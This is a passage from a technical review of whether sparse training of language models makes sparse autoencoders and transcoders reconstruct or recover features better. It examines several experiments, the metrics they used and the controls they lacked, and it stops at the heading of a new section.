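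The second requirement also matters for SAEs, because a larger dictionary can split a latent into more specific ones. A neuron that looks monosemantic to a person may still respond to several things that an SAE could separate, such as the same word in different languages.

### From neurons to latents

None of these researchers trained an SAE on their sparse models. Yang and colleagues used SAEs only on dense models. Gao and colleagues trained "bridges" that translate between a dense model and a weight-sparse one, and they liken each bridge to an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations, but a bridge decomposes the dense model, not the sparse one. Korznikov and colleagues, by contrast, scored both a sparse model's neurons and the SAE latents trained on them.

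An SAE can copy sparse units exactly if its L0 is high enough. At a lower L0, it has to merge or drop some of them. In the TopK language models, an SAE with one latent per coordinate could reproduce the 1,024-dimensional stream exactly at an L0 of 64. For MoE-X, it would need an average L0 of 166, which is near the top of the range that Karvonen and colleagues recommend for testing. For a weight-sparse model that keeps a quarter of 2,048 values, it would need an L0 of 512.

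Sparse training may also help an SAE less than it helps a person reading neurons, since an SAE can already find features that are hard to read only because they don't align with individual neurons. MoE-X's neurons and GPT-2 Small's SAE latents scored similarly, which is consistent with this. Sparse training may have made MoE-X's neurons about as interpretable as the latents an SAE finds in a dense model, which would leave an SAE trained on MoE-X little to improve. The comparison is loose because the neurons came from an MLP and the latents from the residual stream.

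With SoLU, an SAE could even look better than it is. Applied to $(4,0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0,0)$, SoLU returns vectors with squared lengths of about 14.4 and 0.27. An SAE that ignored the second pattern would add only 0.27 to its squared error, about 1/54 of what ignoring the first would add. The LayerNorm then gives both vectors the same length, so the rest of the model receives the second pattern as strongly as the first. An SAE trained on activations from before the LayerNorm could therefore have a low normalised MSE and still seriously damage the model's performance when its reconstruction replaces the real activations.

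## Do sparse autoencoders trained afterwards reconstruct better?

A search turned up only two experiments in which researchers trained SAEs on a language model made sparse during pretraining, though it may have missed some. In one, Korznikov and colleagues test whether an SAE recovers known neurons. The other compares SAEs on sparse and dense versions of the same small model. The SAE on the best sparse version had fewer active latents but a larger reconstruction error, so its dictionary could be better, worse or no different.

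### The TinyStories experiment

The comparison comes from *Training for Interpretability*, the third of four essays on Substack. A reader's comment on the first essay, *The Interpretability Illusion*, addresses the author as Hiskias. That first essay cites research from 2025, so the experiment dates from 2025 or later. *Training for Interpretability* is an informal publication. It reports one training run for each version of the model, and most of its figures are rounded.

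Every version of the model was a GPT-2-style transformer with six layers and a 384-dimensional residual stream. Each had about 30 million parameters, including 10.6 million outside the embeddings, the tables that link tokens to vectors. All were trained on TinyStories for 50,000 steps with the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size. Two versions had an L1 penalty, one with a coefficient of 0.001 and the other 0.01. Two others used a TopK rule, which kept only the neurons with the largest activations in each layer, 10 per cent of them in one version and 25 per cent in the other. If the MLPs have the usual width of four times the residual stream, that is about 154 or 384 of 1,536 neurons.

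The author also tried two penalties that target superposition more directly. One penalizes correlation between neurons, and the other penalizes neurons that fire in many kinds of context.

The author scored polysemanticity as the entropy of each neuron's activation across a set of semantic categories, which measures how evenly the activation is spread. They also judged 20 random neurons from each version by hand, using the ten examples that activated each neuron most. The table gives the main result for each method.

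| Constraint during training | Perplexity | Change in polysemanticity | Judged monosemantic, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | | 5 |
| L1, coefficient 0.001 | about 22.8 | −5% | Not reported |
| TopK, 10 per cent | about 20.5 | −30% | 9 |
| Penalty on correlated neurons | about 21.3 | +15% | 4 |
| Penalty on varied contexts | about 20.3 | −20% | 7 |

The L1 penalty raised the loss by 0.14 nats, four times as much as TopK did, and barely changed the polysemanticity score. About 60 per cent of neurons were still active on a given input, down from 85 per cent without the penalty, whereas Cetin and colleagues combined L1 with ReLU and got below 1 per cent. The author thinks that the penalty dampened all activations instead of making neurons selective. Rescaling alone would not have raised the perplexity, so the penalty must also have changed what the model computes. The experiment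 tested only mild sparsity, so it provides little evidence about what a strong L1 penalty would do.

TopK at 10 per cent did much better. For scale, a neuron that goes from firing equally in ten categories to firing equally in five lowers its entropy by 30 per cent. But about 35 per cent of the neurons in this model never fired on the validation set, and the author doesn't explain how they entered the average. Such neurons have no distribution over categories, and if the calculation gave them an entropy of zero, that would lower the average by about 35 per cent even if the live neurons were as mixed as before. The hand ratings also favour TopK, but the difference between 9 and 5 neurons out of 20 is only about 1.4 standard errors, and the author doesn't mention rating them blind.

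The author then froze the models and trained SAEs on them. The TopK model gave a lower L0 and a higher MSE than the dense model. The essay gives no figures for these differences and does not specify the SAE's design or where in the model it was trained. The author had expected a simpler representation to be easier to reconstruct. They tentatively suggest that forced sparsity differs from natural sparsity. TopK makes the pattern of activations sparse, but the features in it may still be "entangled or overlapping".

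### Lower L0 with a higher error

Giving the SAE a stronger sparsity penalty can produce the same result without changing the language model. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fits sparse dictionaries to a model's unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the final activation vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. One coefficient in the dictionary's training loss sets the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Raising such a coefficient usually leaves fewer latents active and more of the matrix unexplained, even though the matrix is no more entangled than before.

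Two SAEs at different L0 values therefore can't show which model is easier to decompose. The invented numbers below show why.

| Model | Normalised MSE at L0 = 30 | Normalised MSE at L0 = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Sparse, easier to decompose | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Sparse, harder to decompose | 0.19 | 0.13 |

Suppose an analyst compares a dense model's SAE at an L0 of 60 with a sparse model's SAE at an L0 of 30. The sparse model's SAE has the higher error in both cases, 0.13 or 0.19 against 0.10. Only a comparison within a column shows whether sparse training helped.

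Matching L0 is easy with a TopK SAE because the analyst chooses it. In the TinyStories experiment, L0 differed between models, which suggests that the author used an SAE with an L1 penalty and did not set L0 directly. Matching L0 with such SAEs requires training them at several penalty strengths. *Aligned Training* (2026) proposes a new way of training SAEs and tests it thoroughly, using two language models, three dictionary sizes and four sparsity levels. It finds an improvement at matched L0 in every combination. To compare a sparse language model with a dense one, researchers would need to train SAEs on each with a similar range of dictionary sizes and sparsity levels.

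Comparing the two models at the same L0 might still be unfair, because they may not have the same number of active features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns incorrect features. In one of its toy models, which has 50 known features in 40 dimensions, the SAE's dictionary directions resembled one another least when its L0 roughly matched the true number of active features, across five random seeds. A lower L0 is therefore not better in itself. If sparse training reduced the number of active features from 60 to 30, an SAE with an L0 of 30 would suit the sparse model but be too sparse for the dense one. Curves across a range of L0 values would show both models near their own best settings, which can be roughly located by finding where the dictionary directions overlap least.

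### The scale of the activations

Raw MSE also depends on the size of the activations. Dividing them all by 10 divides raw MSE by 100 but leaves normalised MSE unchanged. This dependence matters most for models trained with an L1 penalty.

Scale can change L0 as well. If every activation is $s$ times its original size, an SAE that scales its latents to match has the loss

$$\lVert sx-s\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert sz\rVert_1=s^2\left(\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\frac{\lambda}{s}\lVert z\rVert_1\right).$$

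The reconstruction error shrinks with the square of $s$, but the penalty shrinks only in proportion to $s$, so when $s=0.1$, the same coefficient $\lambda$ acts as if it were ten times larger. An SAE trained on the smaller activations will usually have a lower L0 and a higher normalised MSE, even though the features are the same.

An example with one latent shows the effect on both kinds of error. Let $\lambda=1$, and let the activation consist of one feature of strength $a$. The best latent value is $a-\tfrac12$, or zero if $a$ is below $\tfrac12$. A feature of strength 3 is reconstructed as 2.5, with a squared error of 0.25, or 3 per cent of the squared activation. At strength 0.3, the same feature is reconstructed as zero, with a squared error of 0.09, or 100 per cent of the squared activation.

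Smaller activations could therefore explain the TinyStories result if the author normalised the MSE, but probably not if the author used raw MSE, because shrinking the activations should then have lowered the error. It is unclear from the essay which was used. TopK doesn't directly encourage small activations, so scale may not be the cause, and rescaling each model's activations before training the SAE is an easy way to rule it out. *Learning to Read Out* takes this precaution with weight matrices from different stages of training. It subtracts the average row, then divides by the root mean square of the resulting entries, so that a checkpoint with large weights doesn't dominate the dictionary.

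Normalised MSE can also be misleading when a few directions hold most of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore tracks the share of variance along the leading direction, the one in which activations vary most. If this direction holds 90 per cent of the variance in a dense model, and an SAE reconstructs it perfectly but captures only half of the rest, the normalised MSE is 0.05. If a sparse model has no dominant direction and its SAE captures 80 per cent of the variance, the normalised MSE is 0.20. The dense model's score is four times better, even though its SAE captures a smaller share of the variance outside the leading direction.

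An activation penalty could plausibly produce this illusion, because L1 penalizes very large activations heavily. Researchers can check for it by removing the leading direction from both the activations and their reconstructions, then recomputing the error.

### Are the features still entangled?

If the author is right that TopK left features entangled, an SAE should do worse on the TopK model at the same L0, after correcting for scale, and its latents should respond to mixtures of unrelated contexts. The author measured only the L0 and MSE of the SAEs, so neither prediction has been tested yet. Reconstruction and interpretability can move in different directions, as the theory of sparse codes already suggested.

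A higher error could even come from better-separated neurons. If 154 equally strong, independent neurons are active on each token, an SAE with one latent per neuron and an L0 of 50 can capture only 50 of them, which leaves 68 per cent of the squared length unexplained. But if all 1,536 neurons in a dense layer are active and rise and fall together in 50 fixed patterns, an SAE could reconstruct the layer exactly with 50 latents, even if every neuron were polysemantic. SAEs need fewer latents when there are regularities across neurons, so sparse training could raise the error by removing those regularities.

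One could test this by comparing the SAE with a trivial dictionary that keeps the 50 largest neurons and sets the others to zero. If the SAE reconstructs much better than this dictionary in the dense model but barely better in the TopK model, the TopK model has little shared structure left to compress. People would still have to inspect the neurons to find out whether they are monosemantic.

The penalty on correlated neurons shows why that inspection matters. It reduced correlation by about 40 per cent, but the polysemanticity score rose by about 15 per cent. In the paper's example, one neuron combines mammals with verbs and another combines birds with adjectives. Their activity can be unrelated even though both are polysemantic. Independent neurons would be hard for an SAE to compress whether or not they were interpretable, so a high MSE does not show whether a model's neurons are interpretable.

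### Other controls

The dense comparison model should have the same loss as the sparse model it is compared with. The gap for the TopK model was small, at 0.035 nats, and using an earlier checkpoint of the dense model, with a perplexity of 20.5, could have closed it. The L1 model's gap of 0.14 nats is more serious.

Width is harder to match because 35 per cent of the TopK model's neurons are dead, which leaves about 1,000 of the 1,536 in each layer. A dictionary of 6,144 latents therefore has four latents per neuron in the dense model but about six per live neuron in the TopK model, which should make the TopK model easier to reconstruct. A second dense model with 1,000 neurons per layer would separate the effect of sparsity from that of lost width. The author also says the dead neurons might fire on text unlike the validation set, so live neurons should be counted on the same text used for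 the SAE.

The comparison needs several random seeds for both the language model and the SAE. With one run per version, as in the TinyStories experiment, nobody can tell how much of a difference came from chance. SAEs that start from different random weights can learn different latents from identical activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* counts a latent as shared between two SAEs if the second has a direction whose cosine similarity with it is at least 0.7. A higher share of such latents would be a useful sign that sparse training had made the dictionary easier to find.

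Finally, the analyst should put each reconstruction back into its model and measure how much the loss rises. Reconstruction error treats all variance alike, but some directions may barely affect the model's output while others with little variance affect it strongly. It is safest to report both the increase in nats and the fraction of loss recovered, because dense and sparse models may well differ in how much they depend on a given layer, and the fraction alone could then mislead. Suppose that substitution raises the loss by 0.05 nats in both a dense and a sparse model, and that setting the layer to zero raises it by 1 nat in the dense model and 0.25 in the sparse one. The SAEs did equal damage, but the fractions recovered are 95 per cent in the dense model and 80 per cent in the sparse one.

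### SAEs on random transformers

Even a well-controlled comparison depends on scores that may not measure learned features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and of versions of these models with random weights. In some versions, they replaced each weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, and either replaced the embeddings too or kept the trained ones. Another version was Pythia before its first training step. Most of the SAEs were TopK, with $k=32$ and 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions.

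Their main interpretability score was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) on the fuzzing test, which they ran on 100 latents from each SAE. AUROC is the probability that the judge model rates a correctly marked example higher than an incorrectly marked one, so guessing scores 0.5. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Reconstruction measures were broadly similar. A control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding scored close to chance.

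Heap and colleagues suggest that language may already have a sparse structure, which random layers preserve or even amplify. In a toy example, they packed three sparse signals into two dimensions, passed them through a random two-layer MLP, and could still read sparse signals from the output. A latent that fires on one word can be easy to describe and reconstruct even when it doesn't reflect any computation the model learned.

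The scores do distinguish trained models from random ones in some settings. The gap was larger in Pythia-70M than in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear gap in one-layer transformers. Trained chess models also yielded much more meaningful structure than random ones. The TinyStories model has only about 30 million parameters, so it may be small enough for automated scores to still work. The warning is more serious for anyone who repeats the experiment with a larger model.

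Heap and colleagues did find one clear difference between trained and random models. They measured the entropy of each latent's activation over tokens, which is higher when the activation is spread over more distinct tokens. In trained models this entropy rose from layer to layer, which fits the idea that later layers contain more abstract features. In random models it tended to stay lower, because many latents responded to just one token or a few. Takahashi and colleagues took low token entropy as evidence of interpretability in their TopK models, but here it is typical of untrained networks. If an SAE on a sparse model has latents that are easier to describe, researchers should check whether those latents are merely more tied to single words.

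A random control is especially useful for TopK because a TopK layer is sparse even before training, whereas an L1 penalty makes a model sparser only through training. One could train SAEs on dense and TopK models, each with trained and with random weights. If TopK has the same advantage over the dense model with random weights as with trained ones, the advantage comes from the TopK rule rather than from learned features. Heap and colleagues warn that loss recovered is not meaningful for the random models, whose loss is very poor with or without the SAE. The control therefore has to rely on reconstruction, interpretability scores and token entropy.

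### A spatial penalty in a vision transformer

SAE statistics can also change without any improvement in single neurons. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, arranged some of an image classifier's units on a two-dimensional grid. During training, they added a penalty on the squared difference between the weights of neighbouring units:

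$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{topo}}=\alpha\sum_{(i,j)}\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert^2 .$$

One study trained a vision transformer on ImageNet-100 with three seeds at each of three penalty strengths, and trained an SAE on the sixth of its 12 blocks. With the strongest penalty, the average L0 fell by 11 per cent, from 1,274 to 1,134, and the share of dead latents rose from 0.2 to 3.8 per cent. The monosemanticity of neurons, measured by how selectively they responded to the 100 image classes, stayed nearly the same (0.234 and 0.236 on a scale from 0 to 1). The SAE's latents did not become significantly more selective either.

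Ranka and colleagues take a lower L0 and more dead latents as signs of a sparser, more specialised representation, but dead latents could equally be wasted space in the dictionary. Accuracy also fell along with L0, from 61.2 to 59.6 per cent. Across the nine models, accuracy explained 72 per cent of the variance in L0, so the representation may have become simpler partly because the classifier was worse. Ranka and colleagues leave the obvious control, a classifier with matched accuracy, for future work.

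Their SAEs were hardly sparse. The layer has 384 dimensions, so an L0 above 1,100 means about three active latents per dimension. But the paper describes the SAE as TopK with $k=32$, which allows at most 32 active latents. In an additional test in the appendix, an SAE with an L1 penalty has an L0 of 1,304 on the ordinary classifier, so the main figures may come from a similar SAE. If so, the scale problem applies here too, because halving all the weights would cut the spatial penalty to a quarter, and the smaller activations would lower the L0 of an SAE with a fixed L1 coefficient.

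The penalty changed how the units worked together. For each image class, Ranka and colleagues took the 16 units that responded most strongly and copied their activations from an image of that class into the model's processing of a different image. Under the strongest penalty, this changed the classifier's output 2.79 times as much as copying 16 random units did, compared with 1.68 times in the ordinary model. A training penalty can therefore make groups of units more influential while leaving each unit as polysemantic as before. The experiment penalised weights in an image classifier, so it is only an analogy for activation penalties in language models, but it is a good reason to examine neurons and latents directly instead of relying on L0 alone.

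### Training with the SAE in the loss

Developers can also optimise for SAEs directly by training them alongside the language model and adding the SAEs' errors to the model's loss. *The Interpretability Illusion* proposes this, and *Training for Interpretability* names it as the next experiment. Its proponents report that replacing activations with reconstructions from newly trained SAEs raises the loss less at a given L0. This measure is close to what the training optimised, and a model could improve on it by merging features so that an SAE needs fewer latents. SAEs are a more independent test of models trained with an ordinary activation penalty, because those models never trained against an SAE. For models trained alongside SAEs, stronger evidence would be people's ratings of the latents, or results on tasks such as chess where the right features are known in advance.

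## If the true sparse units are known, does a sparse autoencoder find them?

Researchers can score a dictionary on chess because they know in advance what a model of the game should represent. Korznikov and colleagues made a similar test possible on ordinary text by training a language model whose MLPs have a known sparse structure, published in October 2026 as the Sparse Transformer. An SAE they trained on one of its layers reconstructed the layer's output well, but the SAE's dictionary bore little resemblance to the units that produced that output.

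### A layer that fits the SAE's assumption

Each MLP in the Sparse Transformer computes

$$y=V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)\big).$$

In the main model, a layer has 8,192 neurons and $K$ is 8. Korznikov and colleagues call a neuron's row of $V_{\text{in}}$ its key and its column of $V_{\text{out}}$ its value vector, $v_i$. The output on any token is therefore

$$y=\sum_{i\in S(x)}a_i\,v_i,$$

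where $S(x)$ is the set of at most eight neurons that fire and $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, which is never negative. An SAE's decoder has exactly this form. With 8,192 latents, eight of them active, it could use the value vectors themselves as its dictionary. In an ordinary model, researchers can only assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. Here the architecture guarantees it, and anyone can read the directions off the weights.

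The SAE in this test is trained on the output $y$, because an SAE trained on the 8,192 sparse neuron activations could simply copy them. The output is in superposition. It sums the contributions of eight neurons in only 256 dimensions, and there are 32 value vectors for every dimension.

### How much width sparsity requires

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models on TinyStories, each with five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream, for about 4.9 billion tokens. The MLPs were between 1 and 64 times as wide as the stream. $K$ was 8, 16, 32 or 64, and a fifth set of models had no TopK rule and served as dense baselines. If $M$ is the width multiplier, the final validation loss roughly follows

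$$\mathcal{L}=1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015}.$$

Lowering $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss slightly, which an MLP $8^{0.015/0.038}\approx2.3$ times wider can offset. The ends of the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two exponents give a range of about 1.9 to 3.0 for this factor.

The formula explains 94 per cent of the variation in loss, but most of that variation comes from width. At $M=32$ it predicts a loss of 1.40 for $K=64$ and 1.44 for $K=8$. The actual loss for $K=8$ was 1.466, so the error is more than half the predicted difference between the two. The factor of 2.3 is therefore a rough guide.

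It also compares one sparse model with another. The main sparse model, with $K=8$, needed 8,192 neurons per layer to match the loss of a dense model with 1,024. Korznikov and colleagues think this extra width is practical at larger scale, because mixture-of-experts models already widen their MLPs by 8 to 64 times without a proportional increase in computation. All 35 models share a random seed and the order of the training data, which makes comparisons between them cleaner but leaves no estimate of how much the loss would vary from run to run.

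### Are the units worth finding?

The value vectors correctly describe what the layer adds to the residual stream, but each neuron may not stand for something a person would recognise. To test whether it does, Korznikov and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compute automated interpretability scores for 100 random neurons from each of four models. For each neuron, they used ten passages where it was active and ten where it was silent, so chance is 0.5.

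| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, loss-matched | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, width-matched | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, $K=8$ | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Comparison with the loss-matched model rules out the possibility that the sparse neurons are clearer only because the sparse model has learned less. Width accounts for little of the gain, as shown by comparison with the width-matched model, which is the same as the sparse one except that it lacks the TopK rule.

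The active passages in this test were more likely to contain strong activations than weak ones, so a neuron could score well even if its weak activations were mixed. Korznikov and colleagues also published records of 20 random neurons, including their weak activations, and found all 20 interpretable. A neuron in layer 2 that fires on "lesson" in phrases like "learned a hard lesson" still responds to related phrases, such as "learned that", at a tenth of its peak. A neuron in layer 3 fires on the dash or colon before a surprise, as in "something strange - a lit fire", but at a tenth of its peak it also fires on words like "that" and "it" in sentences that contain no surprise. The sparse neurons are much cleaner than the dense ones, but some are not monosemantic across their whole activation range.

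The model's neurons clearly affect its predictions. For each of 16 prompts, Korznikov and colleagues looked for a small set of neurons that could reproduce the model's prediction with every other neuron set to zero. In 15 cases, 50 neurons or fewer gave the expected word at least 95 per cent of its original probability, and the median was 12. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to predict "eat". Setting those 11 to zero cut the word's probability to a fifth, whereas setting 11 random neurons to zero hardly changed it. For some predictions, other neurons could make up for the missing ones. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" in another prompt, but without them the model kept 90 per cent of the word's probability.

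### The recovery test

Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the MLP in layer 2, the middle of the five layers. Both had 8,192 latents with eight active. The SAE reconstructed the MLP's output $y$ from $y$ itself, while the transcoder predicted $y$ from the MLP's input $x$.

To compare each dictionary with the value vectors, they used mean-max cosine similarity (MMCS). For each true vector $u_i$, one finds the most similar learned vector $r_j$, then averages over all $N$ true vectors:

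$$\text{MMCS}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\,\cos(u_i,r_j).$$

A score of 1 means that every true vector has an exact counterpart. Even a dictionary of random vectors would score well above 0, because each true vector is compared with the closest of 8,192 dictionary vectors. In 256 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is approximately normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{256}=0.0625$. The largest of 8,192 such values is on average about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean, so a random dictionary would score about $3.8\times0.0625\approx0.24$. This chance score would be higher if the value vectors mostly occupied a lower-dimensional space. In 100 dimensions it would be about 0.37.

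The SAE reached a normalised MSE of 0.038 and an MMCS of 0.465, while the transcoder reached 0.010 and 0.709. If the chance level for MMCS is taken as 0.24, the SAE got 30 per cent of the way from chance to perfect recovery and the transcoder 62 per cent. The SAE fell well short of recovering the true units even though it had the right number of active latents and the right dictionary size, and explained 96 per cent of the variance in the output.

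The same ranking held when Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test with three seeds and with other sparsity rules:

| Rule | SAE: normalised MSE | SAE: MMCS | Transcoder: normalised MSE | Transcoder: MMCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $K=4$ | 0.068 | 0.378 | 0.024 | 0.661 |
| TopK, $K=8$ | 0.036 | 0.464 | 0.009 | 0.709 |
| TopK, $K=16$ | 0.025 | 0.469 | 0.007 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, $K=8$ | 0.045 | 0.411 | 0.010 | 0.701 |
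| Matryoshka, $K=8$ | 0.053 | 0.365 | 0.036 | 0.559 |

A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct its input from the first few latents alone, then from a larger group that includes them, and so on, which pushes general features to the front of the list. Raising the SAE's active latents from 8 to 16 cut its error by almost a third but barely changed its recovery of the true units. The Matryoshka transcoder's vectors were closer to the true ones than the ordinary TopK SAE's, even though both had an error of 0.036, so the transcoder's advantage doesn't come only from lower error.

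An average similarity of 0.465 could come from two very different dictionaries. In one, every value vector lies about 62 degrees from its nearest latent. In the other, the SAE has found 30 per cent of the value vectors exactly and matches the rest no better than chance. The second is easier to reconcile with the low reconstruction error, because MMCS counts every neuron equally while the error depends mostly on neurons that fire often and strongly. Firing rates in this model vary widely. Of the 20 neurons in the published records, one fires on 0.45 per cent of tokens and another on 0.01 per cent. A plot of similarity against firing rate would show which description is closer.

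MMCS can also overstate recovery, because two true vectors can match the same latent. If their cosine is 0.8, a single latent halfway between them has a cosine of 0.95 with each but does not separate them. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark of artificial activations, uses a stricter measure that pairs each latent with at most one feature. It also divides the number of different features among the latents' best matches by the number of latents. One-to-one matching could lower the scores in the table but not raise them.

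### Why good reconstruction was not enough

The Sparse Transformer has 8,192 value vectors in 256 dimensions. With eight active, Tropp's condition guarantees recovery only if the vectors are spread almost perfectly, which is unlikely for real weights. But this is a worst-case guarantee, so recovery can still succeed when the condition isn't met. In simulations, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found that recovery started to succeed at about $2k\ln(N/k)$ dimensions, in line with the theory for random directions. With $k=8$ and $N=8{,}192$, this comes to 111 dimensions, well below the Sparse Transformer's 256. If its value vectors behave roughly like random ones, an algorithm given them could work out which neurons had fired.

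An artificial test with the same ratio of 32 directions per dimension suggests that rare features account for much of the failure. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the Sparse Transformer paper, generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them, so this ratio alone does not prevent recovery. When a few were common and most were rare, as in real models, it recovered 43 per cent. Three other SAE designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent while explaining 71 per cent of the variance. All four found mainly the most frequent features.

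Real neurons also fire in related groups, unlike random features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso build such relations into their 16,384 artificial features, for example by making some fire only when a more general "parent" feature is active. None of the five SAE designs they tested recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs came closest, despite reconstructing poorly, but on the Sparse Transformer they did worse at both recovery and reconstruction than the other SAEs with $K=8$. This difference may be because the benchmark contains the kind of hierarchy that Matryoshka SAEs are designed to find, while the neurons in a TopK layer don't have to form one.

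*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an SAE encoder made of one linear map and one simple nonlinearity cannot recover every sparse code, even when the activations contain enough information to do so. The encoder here computes 8,192 weighted sums of the 256 numbers in $y$, so the sums can't all vary independently, and applying a threshold to each one doesn't remove that constraint. The decoder could have learned the true value vectors, as Korznikov and colleagues point out, but the encoder might still activate the wrong ones on some tokens. Training could then favour a different dictionary that suits the encoder better.

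Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the encoder or the dictionary contributes more to SAE failures. On artificial data, they replaced the encoders of trained SAEs with an iterative algorithm that searches for the best sparse code for each input. The results hardly improved, because the dictionary directions were wrong. When the same algorithm had the true dictionary, recovery was nearly perfect with as many as 10,000 features. Learning the dictionary without an encoder, by alternating between updating the codes and the directions, worked well with up to about 500 features. With 5,000, the learned directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. The Sparse Transformer's layer is larger than that, so its SAE may have failed for the same reason. Giving the iterative algorithm the layer's true value vectors would test this.

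A more powerful encoder can make this failure harder to notice. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs that choose their latents one at a time, by matching pursuit, reconstruct better than ordinary SAEs but match the true features worse. The matching pursuit SAEs fit accidental overlaps between features instead of the features themselves.

### What the input adds

A small example shows how access to the input $x$ helps a transcoder. Suppose a layer has three neurons with value vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.71,\,0.71)$. The output $(1,1)$ can come from the first two neurons firing together or from the third firing alone. An SAE receives the same vector in both cases and can always use the third direction, which takes one latent instead of two. A transcoder receives different inputs in the two cases and must also predict the output when only the first or only the second neuron fires,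 which favors representing all three neurons separately.

The transcoder can also solve its task exactly, by copying the layer's keys and value vectors, whereas no exact solution is guaranteed for the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues argue instead that the transcoder has the harder task, since it never receives its target as input, and that it does better because it has to reproduce the layer's behaviour. As evidence that the shared architecture is not the only reason, they point to the runs with a different $K$ or a different sparsity rule, in which the transcoder could no longer match the layer exactly but still did better than the SAE every time. But in each of those runs the transcoder still reads $x$ through a linear map followed by a threshold, much as the layer does, so it keeps most of its structural advantage. Even so, its recovery was incomplete, with an MMCS of only 0.564 between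 its input vectors and the true keys.

Transcoders for ordinary dense models also seem to recover neurons. In a layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that 78 per cent of neurons had a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in a transcoder with about 32,000 latents, and 93 per cent had one in a transcoder with 256,000. Many latents that matched no neuron changed between random seeds, and in TopK transcoders such latents often stayed near their random starting directions. The unmatched latents also contributed little to reproducing how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. If the same happens in the Sparse Transformer, latents that stayed near their starting directions could explain part of the gap between 0.709 and 1.

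For the Sparse Transformer, the goal is to find the neurons, because they are interpretable. In a dense model, though, a latent that copies a polysemantic neuron is itself polysemantic. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe a case in which a transcoder did more than copy neurons. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons fired, and the transcoder had latents that combined two to four neurons into a cleaner representation of "red". They are unsure how much the model itself uses the concepts that transcoders build this way.

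### From sparse units to a dense layer

Korznikov and colleagues also used the known units to study how superposition arises. They trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the 8,192-neuron layer from its inputs and outputs alone. The student MLP reached a normalised MSE of 0.078. For each sparse neuron, they averaged the student's activations over the tokens on which the sparse neuron fired. About 20 student neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the total. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 per cent of each student neuron's activity. One student neuron combined body parts after "own", verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

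The figure of 150 nearly follows from the figure of 20. If each of the 8,192 sparse neurons depends on 20 of the 1,024 student neurons, then an average of 160 sparse neurons depend on each student neuron. The more informative result is that each sparse neuron depends on only 20 student neurons, when an even spread would have used about 819.

The student's weights show the same mixing. Each student neuron's value vector had a typical cosine of 0.60 with the weighted average of the value vectors that neuron combines, compared with 0.15 when the pairing was shuffled. Sparse neurons that often fire together also shared more of the student's neurons than those that rarely do. This last result follows partly from the method, since two sparse neurons that always fired on the same tokens would have identical averages whatever the student had learned.

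The student layer and its teacher produce nearly the same output vectors, one from interpretable neurons and the other from polysemantic ones. An SAE trained on these MLP outputs would face almost the same task in both cases, so making a layer's neurons sparse need not make its output easier to decompose. An activation penalty could still help such an SAE by changing what the model computes.

### The missing comparison

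Korznikov and colleagues trained no SAE on their dense baselines, so there is no dense figure to compare with the sparse model's 0.038, and the experiment doesn't show whether sparse training raised or lowered the quality of the dictionary. MMCS can't provide the comparison because a dense layer has no reference list of interpretable units. All 35 models are public, however, so anyone could train SAEs on the sparse and loss-matched models and compare the SAEs' normalised MSE at the same L0.

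They also didn't measure how interpretable the SAE's latents were. A latent that merged one neuron for "good" with another for "great" would lower the recovery score but might still be easy to understand. Automated interpretability scores alone would be weak evidence, because they can be high even for SAEs that are only partly trained. In *Sanity Checks*, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some of their weights frozen at random values or held close to them. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, close to the 0.90 of fully trained SAEs.

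The recovery scores barely changed across the three seeds for the SAE and transcoder, so random variation in dictionary training doesn't explain the gap between them. All of those runs used one layer of one five-layer model trained on children's stories. A language model trained from another seed, or on more varied text, could give different results. A search in early December 2026 found no replication of the Sparse Transformer and no published reply to it.

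## Does the return of ReLU for cheaper inference also help interpretability?

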